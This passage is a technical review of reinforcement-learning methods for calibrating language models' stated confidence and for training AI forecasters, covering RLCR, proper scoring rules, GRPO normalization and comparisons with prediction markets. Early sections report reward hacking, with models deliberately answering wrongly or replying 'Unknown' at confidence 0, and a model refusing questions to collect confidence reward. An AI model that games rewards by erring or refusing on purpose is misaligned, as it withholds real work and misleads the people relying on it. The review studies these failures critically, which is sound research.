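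| Chance of being right | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and doubled Brier score | Correctness and logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the doubled Brier penalty, a deliberate error beats an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. A larger bonus for correctness would lower that threshold but never remove it. If the bonus is λ, the average reward changes with p at the rate

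λ + log(p/(1 − p))

which is negative for small enough p, whatever the value of λ. The logarithmic penalty for being right at a confidence near zero has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus can always outweigh it. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough.

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each reward. One of their data sets was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed two of the supplied paragraphs at random, which made a question harder if the missing paragraphs were relevant. Accuracy fell most on the harder questions, as the table of rewards would predict:

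| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the hacked replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The damage depended on the data. The doubled Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy on one mathematics set but cut it to about zero on another. Damani and colleagues likewise found that the logarithmic reward destroyed accuracy in a toy guessing game but left it at 59.5% on HotpotQA. Limiting how close the confidence can get to 0 or 1 bounds the logarithmic penalty, and Tan and colleagues saw no hacking when they scaled that penalty down to about a fifth.

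Tan and colleagues designed several proper scoring rules, which are rewards under which reporting confidence honestly is always optimal. Some penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. The trained models mostly erred in the direction that was penalized less. Two checkpoints trained with different proper scoring rules can therefore differ in average confidence even if neither is more accurate.

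A model can also earn confidence reward by refusing to answer. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence before answering. The confidence target was the share of right answers among the model's sampled responses to the same question. In one experiment, they trained for accuracy first and then for confidence alone. The confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. When asked to find x so that the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) are parallel, the model gave a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context. If every sampled response is a refusal, the share of right answers is zero, so a confidence of 0.003 nearly matches the target.

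A software fault could produce a similar result without any refusals. Suppose the prompt asks for a confidence from 0 to 10, but the program that computes the reward divides the number by 100. The highest possible report, 10, then counts as 0.10. If every answer has at least a 10% chance of being right, 10 is always the closest the model can get to an honest report, so it should write 10 every time. The training log would show a confidence stuck near 0.1, and a right answer would earn only 0.2 more reward than a wrong one. Comparing the raw replies with the parsed values would reveal the fault. The risk is realistic because experiments do mix scales. Damani and colleagues had their RLCR model write confidence from 0 to 1 but asked the model trained on correctness alone for a number from 0 to 100.

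### HotpotQA results, decomposed

Damani and colleagues trained the pre-trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one relevant paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on 1,000 questions with all the relevant paragraphs present. The last row of the table is the Brier score of a model that always states its own accuracy:

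| | Before RL | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Constant forecast | 0.239 | 0.233 | 0.235 |

The correctness-trained model stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0 on almost every question. Its Brier score and ECE both equal its error rate of 0.37, as they would if it always stated 100%. Its improvement over the untrained model came entirely from higher accuracy. The untrained model's mean confidence was about 0.93 (its accuracy plus its ECE). A constant confidence of 0.93 at the new accuracy would have given a Brier score of 0.32, so the rise in confidence offset part of the gain.

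RLCR improved the Brier score by a further 0.16. Stating 62.1% confidence for every answer would have achieved 0.135 of that, or about five sixths. The remaining 0.025 required telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which the model could do to some extent (AUROC 0.69). Its confidences were also spread over the whole scale, with many between 0.4 and 0.8, so this run did not collapse.

The same figures show why a run might collapse to a single confidence level. The average RLCR reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. On these questions it would be 0.26 for the correctness-trained model, 0.39 for a model with RLCR's accuracy and the right constant confidence, and 0.41 for the RLCR model itself. Moving from near-certainty to that constant raises the reward by 0.13, while learning which answers to doubt adds only about 0.025.

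RLCR may have mainly taught the model to state a confidence ranking that its token probabilities already contained. The correctness-trained model's token probabilities for its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above that of RLCR's stated confidence, although their ECE was 0.36. But on other question sets, the token probabilities had an average AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for RLCR.

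The written analysis also contributed to RLCR's advantage. When the correctness-trained model had to write an analysis, its Brier score improved only from 0.37 to 0.35, so the prompt explains little of the advantage. But when the RLCR model had to skip the analysis, its score worsened to 0.23, almost the same as a constant forecast's score.

Another of Damani and colleagues' experiments came much closer to collapse. They started from the correctness-trained model and applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence, not to the reasoning or the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but the Brier score was 0.24 and the AUROC was 0.53, about what the model would get by always giving the same confidence.

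RLCR also did less well with other starting models. On HotpotQA, its Brier score was 0.24 with OLMo 2 7B and 0.28 with Qwen3-8B, while a constant confidence would have scored 0.24 with either model. The AUROC was 0.58 for both, up from 0.55 and 0.53, respectively, before training.

### Results on unfamiliar questions

On six question sets outside the training data, RLCR's average AUROC was 0.68 and its Brier score 0.21, compared with 0.50 and 0.46 for the correctness-trained model. The separate results are less impressive:

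| RLCR model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

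TriviaQA was the only question set where the model's confidence scores clearly beat a constant confidence equal to its accuracy on that set. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows the accuracy on a new set in advance, and RLCR's average Brier score does beat the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get on every set. The main problem is that confidence varied much less than accuracy between question sets. The ECE was 0.34 on SimpleQA and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, which implies mean confidences of roughly 0.46 and 0.61. Accuracy differed by 79 percentage points between the two sets, but mean confidence differed by only about 15.

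On CommonsenseQA, the correctness-trained model had an ECE of only 0.09 because it was almost always certain and about 91% of its answers were right. Damani and colleagues call this match between confidence and accuracy spurious. The model's AUROC of 0.50 supports their view, since it means the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence that stays on a few values

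*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* argues that collapse begins before the calibration reward is applied. When asked for their confidence on mathematics problems, three open models gave a value below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. The researchers then trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, in three separate runs, one with RLCR and two with related methods. Across the runs, ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

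On the mathematics tests, the trained RLCR model still gave one of the same three confidence values in 68% of its replies. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on Minerva than on MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

The paper explains this with a gradient argument. Treat the stated confidence as a choice from a list, where the model picks value i with probability πᵢ and earns an average reward uᵢ for it. If J is the average reward over all the values, the gradient that raises or lowers the model's preference for value i is

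gradientᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of samples and 0.30 in the other 1%. Stating 0.30 gives a much better average Brier penalty (0.21 against 0.63), but the gradient toward it is only 0.004. If the model chose each value half the time, the gradient would be 0.106, about 25 times as large. The signal is also intermittent, because a group of eight responses has only an 8% chance of containing 0.30.

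This explains why learning is slow, but honest confidence still earns the highest reward, so longer training might eventually produce it. The argument also assumes that the model's preference for each number changes independently. In a real network, an update that makes 0.95 less likely may also shift the preference for neighbouring numbers.

The paper's test results are also better than its training curves suggest. On eight mathematics datasets, RLCR raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. The model's average Brier score was 0.144, compared with 0.194 if it had always given its accuracy on each dataset as its confidence, so it had learned to tell many right answers from wrong ones. The discrepancy between the test results and the training curves may arise because the training method discards questions on which all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong. If the curves cover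 only the remaining questions, they leave out the clearest cases.

### Widening the range before RL

The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and record the share that are right.
2. Give each response a target confidence halfway between that share and its own correctness (1 or 0).
3. Select equal numbers of responses for each target value.
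4. Train the model to write the target confidence after every response, but train it on the reasoning and answer only where the answer was right.

If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.70 and the wrong ones 0.20. The 50 targets then average 0.40, the model's success rate on the question. The third step is needed because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0 or 1, and training on those would replace one small set of confidence values with another.

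The table shows averages over eight mathematics sets and eight sets on other subjects:

| | Before training | CalibSFT only | RLCR only | CalibSFT, then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 59.3% | 58.5% | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| Mathematics, AUROC | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Mathematics, Brier score | 0.332 | 0.173 | 0.144 | 0.128 |
| Mathematics, ECE | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
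| Other subjects, AUROC | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Other subjects, Brier score | 0.452 | 0.292 | 0.311 | 0.232 |
| Other subjects, ECE | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

On mathematics, the combination improved both calibration and discrimination, and the improvement held across three random seeds. The three most common confidence values now made up only 21% of replies. On other subjects, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but lowered AUROC, so its gain came from rescaling the confidences. Even the combination scored worse on these subjects than it would have by giving every answer in a dataset the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on that dataset. That would give an average score of about 0.21.

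On DROP, the reading test, choosing by ECE would have meant choosing the wrong model. A model trained with DCPO, one of the related methods, had an ECE of 0.02 but an AUROC of 0.59, because its confidences clustered around its accuracy of 83%. Starting from CalibSFT produced a model that ranked its answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.76, but needed recalibration, because its ECE was 0.14 and its Brier score rose from 0.133 to 0.165.

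Collecting the 50 responses per question for CalibSFT took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 for RLCR itself. Ten responses per question also worked and took only 32 GPU-hours.

Damani and colleagues had already raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 by fine-tuning the model on 500 solutions with analyses written by a stronger model before RLCR on mathematics. But accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, because the model often worked out the right answer and then put an arbitrary number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

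### The claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma and colleagues argue that a single reward cannot train both accuracy and calibration well. Suppose a model's average confidence on a question is above its accuracy, and its more confident responses are right more often. Training can lower the average confidence by making the confident responses less likely, but this also makes right answers less likely. They prove that, under these conditions, the gradient for calibration points partly against the gradient for accuracy.

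The proof treats accuracy as a fixed target for the confidence to approach. But raising accuracy also closes the gap. If the calibration objective is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the gradient includes changes in both, the two goals agree whenever

Var(correctness) > Cov(correctness, confidence)

An overconfident model usually meets this condition because its confidence hardly varies. On a question that it answers correctly half the time, the variance of correctness is 0.25. If the variance of its confidence is 0.001, as Ma and colleagues report after GRPO, the covariance between confidence and correctness cannot exceed 0.016.

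The RLCR reward supports the same conclusion. At a confidence of 0.9, the calibration term raises the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer from 1 to 1.8, which strengthens the incentive for accuracy. The term weakens that incentive only when confidence is below 0.5.

A better argument for separate rewards is that RLCR gives good reasoning less credit when a poorly chosen confidence number follows it. A right answer earns 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.51 at 0.3. Ma and colleagues' Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) avoids this by rewarding the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. Its confidence target combines the correctness of the response with the accuracy of the whole group, which is less noisy than a single outcome.

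Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward, which is based on the absolute difference between the confidence and the target, is not a proper scoring rule. If the target were the outcome of a single response, this reward would push every confidence to 0 or 1. Using the accuracy of a group of responses as the target largely prevents this. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and writes eight responses, its reward is highest on average when it reports the median group accuracy, 0.625.

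Ma and colleagues report that DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO on five mathematics sets, beat RLCR by 4.3 percentage points, and cut ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. Other teams found a much smaller cost to a shared reward, or none:

- Damani and colleagues measured 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for the correctness reward on HotpotQA, and 72.7% and 72.9% on mathematics.
- *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports 65.3% for RLCR on mathematics, 64.2% for the correctness reward and 64.7% for DCPO. DCPO had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.12 against 0.14) but also a lower AUROC (0.78 against 0.82).
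- Li and colleagues compared a shared reward with separate ones in their own method. The shared reward gave higher accuracy on mathematics, 52.8% against 49.9%.

The starting models, training data and test sets differ, and several of the math test sets have only 30 problems, so differences of a few points may not mean much. Even so, a conflict built into the gradients should have appeared more consistently.

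Separate rewards may help more with discrimination on unfamiliar tasks. Li and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on programming, where both versions solved 77% of the problems. The AUROC was 0.74 with separate rewards and 0.52 with a shared one, so confidence under the shared reward barely distinguished working programs from failing ones.

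## Information gain: models trained on resolved forecasts

RLCR scores a model's confidence in its own answers. A model that forecasts events cannot make a low forecast accurate by failing on purpose, so developers can use a proper scoring rule as the whole reward. The score may still improve because the model hedges more, leans further toward "no" or gives steadier answers.

### The bias–information–noise model

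*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that separates these explanations in human forecasts. The paper illustrates it with two fair coins and a forecaster who estimates the probability that both land heads. Without further information, the right forecast is 0.25. Someone who sees the first coin should say 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails, and this variation is useful because it follows the outcome. Someone who thinks each coin has a 60% chance of heads will say 0.36, which is bias. Someone who mistakes an unrelated coin for the first one will also switch between 0.5 and 0, but those changes have nothing to do with the outcome, so they are noise.

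For real events, the model assumes an unobserved quantity Z\*, the sum of all signals for and against the event, including signals that don't exist yet. The event happens if Z\* is positive. Z\* has a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean is set by the base rate. The forecaster's reading of the signals, Z, is also normal, and three parameters describe how it relates to Z\*:

bias μ = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

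information γ = Cov(Z, Z\*)

noise δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

The forecaster then reports

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Information runs from 0 (no relevant signals) to 1 (all of them). The formula gives the correct probability only if the reading has no bias or noise, so the model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own.

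Noise here means any variation unrelated to the outcome, not just disagreement between repeated samples. If a language model misreads an irrelevant article the same way every time, its five forecasts will agree but still be noisy.

Satopää and colleagues fit the parameters for two groups of forecasters together. They start from a uniform prior and use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method, to draw thousands of parameter sets in proportion to how well they explain the data. The share of draws in which one group has less noise, for example, is the probability that it does. To convert differences between the groups into changes in the Brier score, they move the parameters from one group's values to the other's, one at a time. The change attributed to each parameter depends on the order. Suppose one group has no information and unlimited noise, with a Brier score of 0.5, and the other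 is always right. Removing the noise first lowers the score by 0.25, and adding information then lowers it by another 0.25. Adding information first changes nothing, because with unlimited noise the forecasts still don't track the outcomes, and removing the noise then lowers the score by 0.5. The method averages over all possible orders, which attributes 0.375 of the improvement to removing noise and 0.125 to adding information.

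Besides normality, the method assumes that everyone in a group has the same parameters and that the questions are independent and share a base rate. In simulations by Satopää and colleagues, moderate violations of normality and independence did little harm.

Murphy's terms need none of these assumptions, but they divide the score differently. In the new model, bias covers only forecasts that are too high or too low overall. Overconfidence counts as noise, because random error in the reading pushes forecasts too far from the base rate. Murphy's reliability term includes both bias and overconfidence. Noise also lowers Murphy's resolution term, because it mixes likely events with unlikely ones.

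### Rescaling can look like information

The information parameter is not a pure measure of how well a forecaster separates cases. Take a forecaster with γ = 0.3, δ = 0.3, no bias and a base rate of 50%. If this forecaster learned about the noise and corrected for it, the order of the forecasts would stay the same. But Satopää and colleagues show that the corrected forecasts would be indistinguishable from those of a noise-free forecaster with information of

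γ² / (γ + δ)

which is 0.15. Using their formula for the expected Brier score, the correction lowers the score from 0.242 to 0.226. The decomposition credits 0.039 to reduced noise and subtracts 0.024 for lost information, although the correction only relabelled the forecasts. Relabelling in the other direction, toward more extreme numbers, raises both estimates.

A claim of added information should therefore be checked against AUROC, which in this model depends only on the base rate and the ratio above.

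### Why human forecasters improved

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast geopolitical events in a tournament funded by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. The organisers assigned some people at random to a tutorial on probability or to teams. Each year they also moved the top 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters". The table uses forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved, and the contributions are percentages of the first group's expected Brier score:

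| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained and trained | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained people, alone and in teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 → 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

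Reduced noise contributed the most in every case, even for the tutorial, which its designers had meant to reduce biases. These estimates suggest that superforecasters' consistency mattered more than the unusual ability to find clues in the news that earlier accounts had credited them with. The fit is approximate. In the last row, the contributions add up to 47%, while the actual score fell by about 58%.

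Rescaling alone does not explain the improvement. The ratio γ²/(γ + δ), calculated from the average estimates, is 0.09 without the tutorial and 0.11 with it, and 0.08 for untrained individuals and 0.41 for superforecasters. Part of the latter gap arises because superforecasters were selected for their good scores.

Averaging several people's forecasts also improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, as Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. Prediction markets reduce noise, reduce bias and combine information.

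### One language model, five scoring rules

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* applied the same decomposition to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions and tested it on 965 others, all drawn from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One question was whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff. Each prompt included summaries of articles published before the forecast date. They trained the model with a variant of GRPO, using eight forecasts per question.

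The researchers trained a separate version of the model under each of five strictly proper scoring rules: the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores, and two "beta" scores. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 0.5. Of the test questions, 28.5% resolved yes, so always forecasting 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model already did better, at 0.1861.

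| Reward | Brier score | Change from untrained (95% interval) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1861 | | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.0213 (−0.0314 to −0.0118) | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.0207 (−0.0304 to −0.0116) | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.0184 (−0.0275 to −0.0096) | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.0181 (−0.0287 to −0.0079) | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
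| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.0130 (−0.0258 to −0.0013) | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |

The estimated contributions, as percentages of the untrained model's Brier score, were:

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Bias as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 58% |
| Logarithmic | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 61% |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 75% |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 78% |
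| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 64% |

Most of each gain came from correcting bias. The untrained model's forecasts were too high on average, and training lowered them. Lowering every forecast by a constant amount on the scale of Z would have corrected the same bias without training. Information accounted for 37% of the estimated gain under the Brier reward and 13% under the logarithmic one. These percentages come from the fitted model, which slightly understates the improvement. For the Brier reward, it estimates a total improvement of 9.9%, but the measured score fell by 11.4%.

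The rise in AUROC confirms that training improved the ordering of the questions, but the typical gain over the untrained model was about 0.015, smaller than the 0.026 in the main run. Three repeat runs with the Brier reward, each with a different random seed, gave AUROCs of 0.733, 0.733 and 0.752. Their average was 0.7395, the same as for three runs with the logarithmic reward.

The paper also concludes that the two rewards produce different kinds of forecaster. Across the repeat runs, it estimates that the models trained on the Brier score had more information than those trained on the logarithmic score (worth 2.46% of the Brier score), but also more noise (−2.28%) and more bias (−1.19%). It gives each difference a probability above 99.9%. But the Brier-trained models would also show more information and more noise at the same AUROC if they simply gave more extreme forecasts. Their higher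 average ECE, 0.066 against 0.043, is consistent with this explanation. The evidence is not decisive, because the decomposition used averages of five forecasts while the AUROCs came from single forecasts.

Taking the median of five forecasts improved discrimination about as much as training did. It raised the untrained model's AUROC from 0.725 to 0.742. Combining the two helped more, with the median forecasts of the main Brier-trained model reaching an AUROC of 0.771.

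Longer reasoning may explain part of the information gain. The two scoring rules with the largest information contributions, Brier and Beta(8,8), also led to the longest replies, averaging 1,089 and 2,692 tokens. The untrained model averaged 663 tokens, and the models trained on the other rules averaged between 363 and 790. The experiment did not hold reply length fixed, so it can't separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of longer replies.

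Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions, and the other two helped create the bias–information–noise model. The company has an interest in showing that training on such questions works. The same software produced the training and test questions, so the language model may also have learned patterns in how the software generates them. A replication on questions from another source would address both concerns.

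### How GRPO pushes forecasts to 0 and 1

Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO can make a model's forecasts much less extreme. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the Brier score as the reward. After ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. An informed forecaster may also give many extreme forecasts, but the model trained with ordinary GRPO sometimes gave a probability of 0% to events that were only very unlikely according to its own reasoning.

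*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the drift, building on an earlier result for yes-or-no events. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes the model aim at a distorted probability, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards the group would get under that outcome.

Suppose an event has probability q and the model's forecasts cluster around p, with a small standard deviation s. The Brier rewards then have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − p)s if the event happens and 2ps if it does not. Dividing by these gives a target with odds of

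q/(1 − q) × p/(1 − p)

If q is 0.1 and the model honestly reports 0.1, the target's odds are 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, a probability of about 1.2%. Once the model reports 1.2%, the target falls to about 0.14%. For any event with a probability below one half, the target is below the current forecast, so the forecasts keep drifting toward 0, while those for events above one half drift toward 1. With normalization, the scoring rule therefore no longer rewards honest forecasts, as a proper scoring rule should.

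When a question has more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten forecasts, but in experiments by Ye and colleagues it made them too extreme. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division. Their Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all of a question's options, so it runs from 0 to 2. Under a logarithmic reward, the model scored worse with the division (0.779) than without it (0.687). Accuracy did not differ significantly, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In Murphy's decomposition, the worse score came mainly from reliability, not resolution.

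### Testing forecasts against market prices

Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 1,265 Polymarket questions. They scored a missing forecast as 0.25 and compared the results with o1, then a leading OpenAI model, and with the market price at the time of each forecast:

| | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
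| Trained with GRPO, no division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another reinforcement learning method that subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Combining seven forecasts probably reduced noise, so the smaller model's lead over o1 (0.011, p < 0.05) doesn't show that training alone put it ahead. The market scored much better than every model. Turtel and colleagues do not report AUROC, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the gain came from relabelling.

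A simulated trading test gives better evidence that a model has information beyond the market price. For each question, the program bought one share of "yes" if the model's forecast was above the market price and one share of "no" if it was below, paying an extra cent for costs. If market prices are calibrated, a forecaster with no information beyond the price can't expect to profit, however cautious or bold its forecasts are. The ReMax model made $52 on bets costing $433, and o1 made $39.

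We can estimate how much of this could be luck from the market's Brier score, the average squared gap between price and outcome, which is roughly the variance of the profit on one share. Over 1,265 independent bets, that gives a standard error of about $14 for the total. The $52 profit is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the $13 lead over o1 could easily be.

Nearly all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. Its bets on those questions won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied, with an interval of 8.0 to 15.7. The model did no better than chance where the market was confident. This pattern suggests the forecasts held some information that the prices lacked, though two other explanations are possible. The market's prices were not perfectly calibrated, so a general lean toward "no" could have earned money. Some prices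 may also have been out of date, because the test excluded only markets in which nobody had traded. The untrained model also made a profit, so training produced only part of the advantage. As in the later study, three authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which generated additional training questions.

### When a model learns only to say 50%

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If an event has a probability of 0.6, a forecast of 0.7 gets a better Brier score than the correct forecast of 0.6 whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The correct forecast is better only on average, by 0.01, and it takes nearly 400 outcomes for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

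Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much this noise impairs training by using simulated events with known probabilities, built from school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one condition, the reward compared the model's number with the correct answer. In another, the answer served as a hidden probability, and the reward used only an outcome drawn from it. For example, a problem with the answer 60 produced an outcome of 100 in 60% of cases and 0 otherwise. A third condition rewarded only correct formatting.

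After training on 512 problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave the correct number about 75% of the time when trained on the answers themselves, about 65% when trained on random outcomes, and about 67.5% when trained with the format reward. With so few examples, training on outcomes was therefore no better than training with the format reward, which carries no information about the answers.

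Levy trained models on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models collapsed to forecasting 50% on every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Unless exactly half the questions resolved yes, the models had not even learned to forecast the base rate.

Levy blames noise in the outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, Levy also regrets using GRPO with the division by the standard deviation, and says this weakens the results from outcome-based training. The division alone should push forecasts toward 0 or 1, so it does not readily explain a collapse to 50%. But GRPO makes any collapse hard to escape, because a group of identical forecasts produces no training signal.

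Levy then replaced the outcomes with market prices, which are much less noisy targets. On the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions, the smallest model's cross-entropy with the market's probabilities (a logarithmic penalty for which lower is better) fell from 1.66 to 0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.62.

These results should be compared with a constant forecast. Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.69. The small model started out far worse than that, and Claude was only slightly better. If the prices averaged 15%, always answering 15% would give 0.42, the same as the trained model. Levy does not report the average price, so the improvement may come largely from a shift toward "no". Training on prices also rewards agreement with the market, and can't show whether a model has information missing from the market price.

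### Better evidence or better reporting

Most of these experiments give the model its evidence in advance. AlphaBet, built by Ye and colleagues, instead searches a dated news archive, reads articles and runs calculations before it forecasts. They trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events, having it forecast each event on several dates and rewarding every forecast. On 230 later events, its Brier score was 0.626, down from 0.731 before training, and its top-rated option was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%.

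A better score could come from finding better articles or from making better forecasts with the same articles. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that each version had found and gave them to four models that could not search. They also asked for forecasts from the question alone:

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
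|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

The articles the trained model found improved every model's score by 0.011 to 0.016. These gains were statistically significant, and two unrelated models shared them, so the trained model must have found evidence that was useful in general. With the articles held fixed, training improved scores by 0.058 to 0.060, about four fifths of the total improvement.

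The last column helps explain that larger gain. Without articles, the trained model still beat the untrained one by 0.035, a difference that can't come from reading. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771. The untrained model did worse than this and the trained model only slightly better, so hedging could explain nearly all of the gain without articles. With articles, the trained model's advantage grew by another 0.023 to 0.025. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the trained model gets more out of what it reads, though better scaling of its forecasts could also contribute. Recalibrating both models' forecasts before comparing them would show whether it does.

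### How AI forecasters compare with people

The strongest AI systems now forecast about as well as good human forecasters in live contests. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that language models with search tools had approached human accuracy on selected older question sets, but these results are harder to interpret because leaked outcomes may explain some published gains.

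Prediction markets, which combine many people's forecasts, are a harder benchmark. Ye and colleagues compared models with market prices from the same dates, on events from March to May 2026, and every model had a worse logarithmic score than the market. The gap was 0.40 for the trained AlphaBet and 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the group, which means the market typically gave the actual outcome about one and a half times the probability that these two models did. The models could read only an archive of English-language news, while traders could use anything they knew, so the gap reflects access to information as well as skill. Stronger models have appeared since.

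## Response style: checks that need no outcomes

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2035, but an evaluator can already check whether a model's answers are consistent by asking the same question in two forms or asking for its confidence on two scales. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong whatever happens in 2035, though answers that agree may still both be wrong.

### Asking about success and failure

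To measure directional tilt, Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, new businesses and exercise routines. One prompt asked for the chance of success from 0 to 100, and a separate prompt asked for the chance of failure. The two should add up to 100, and the skew measures how far they miss:

skew = success − (100 − failure)

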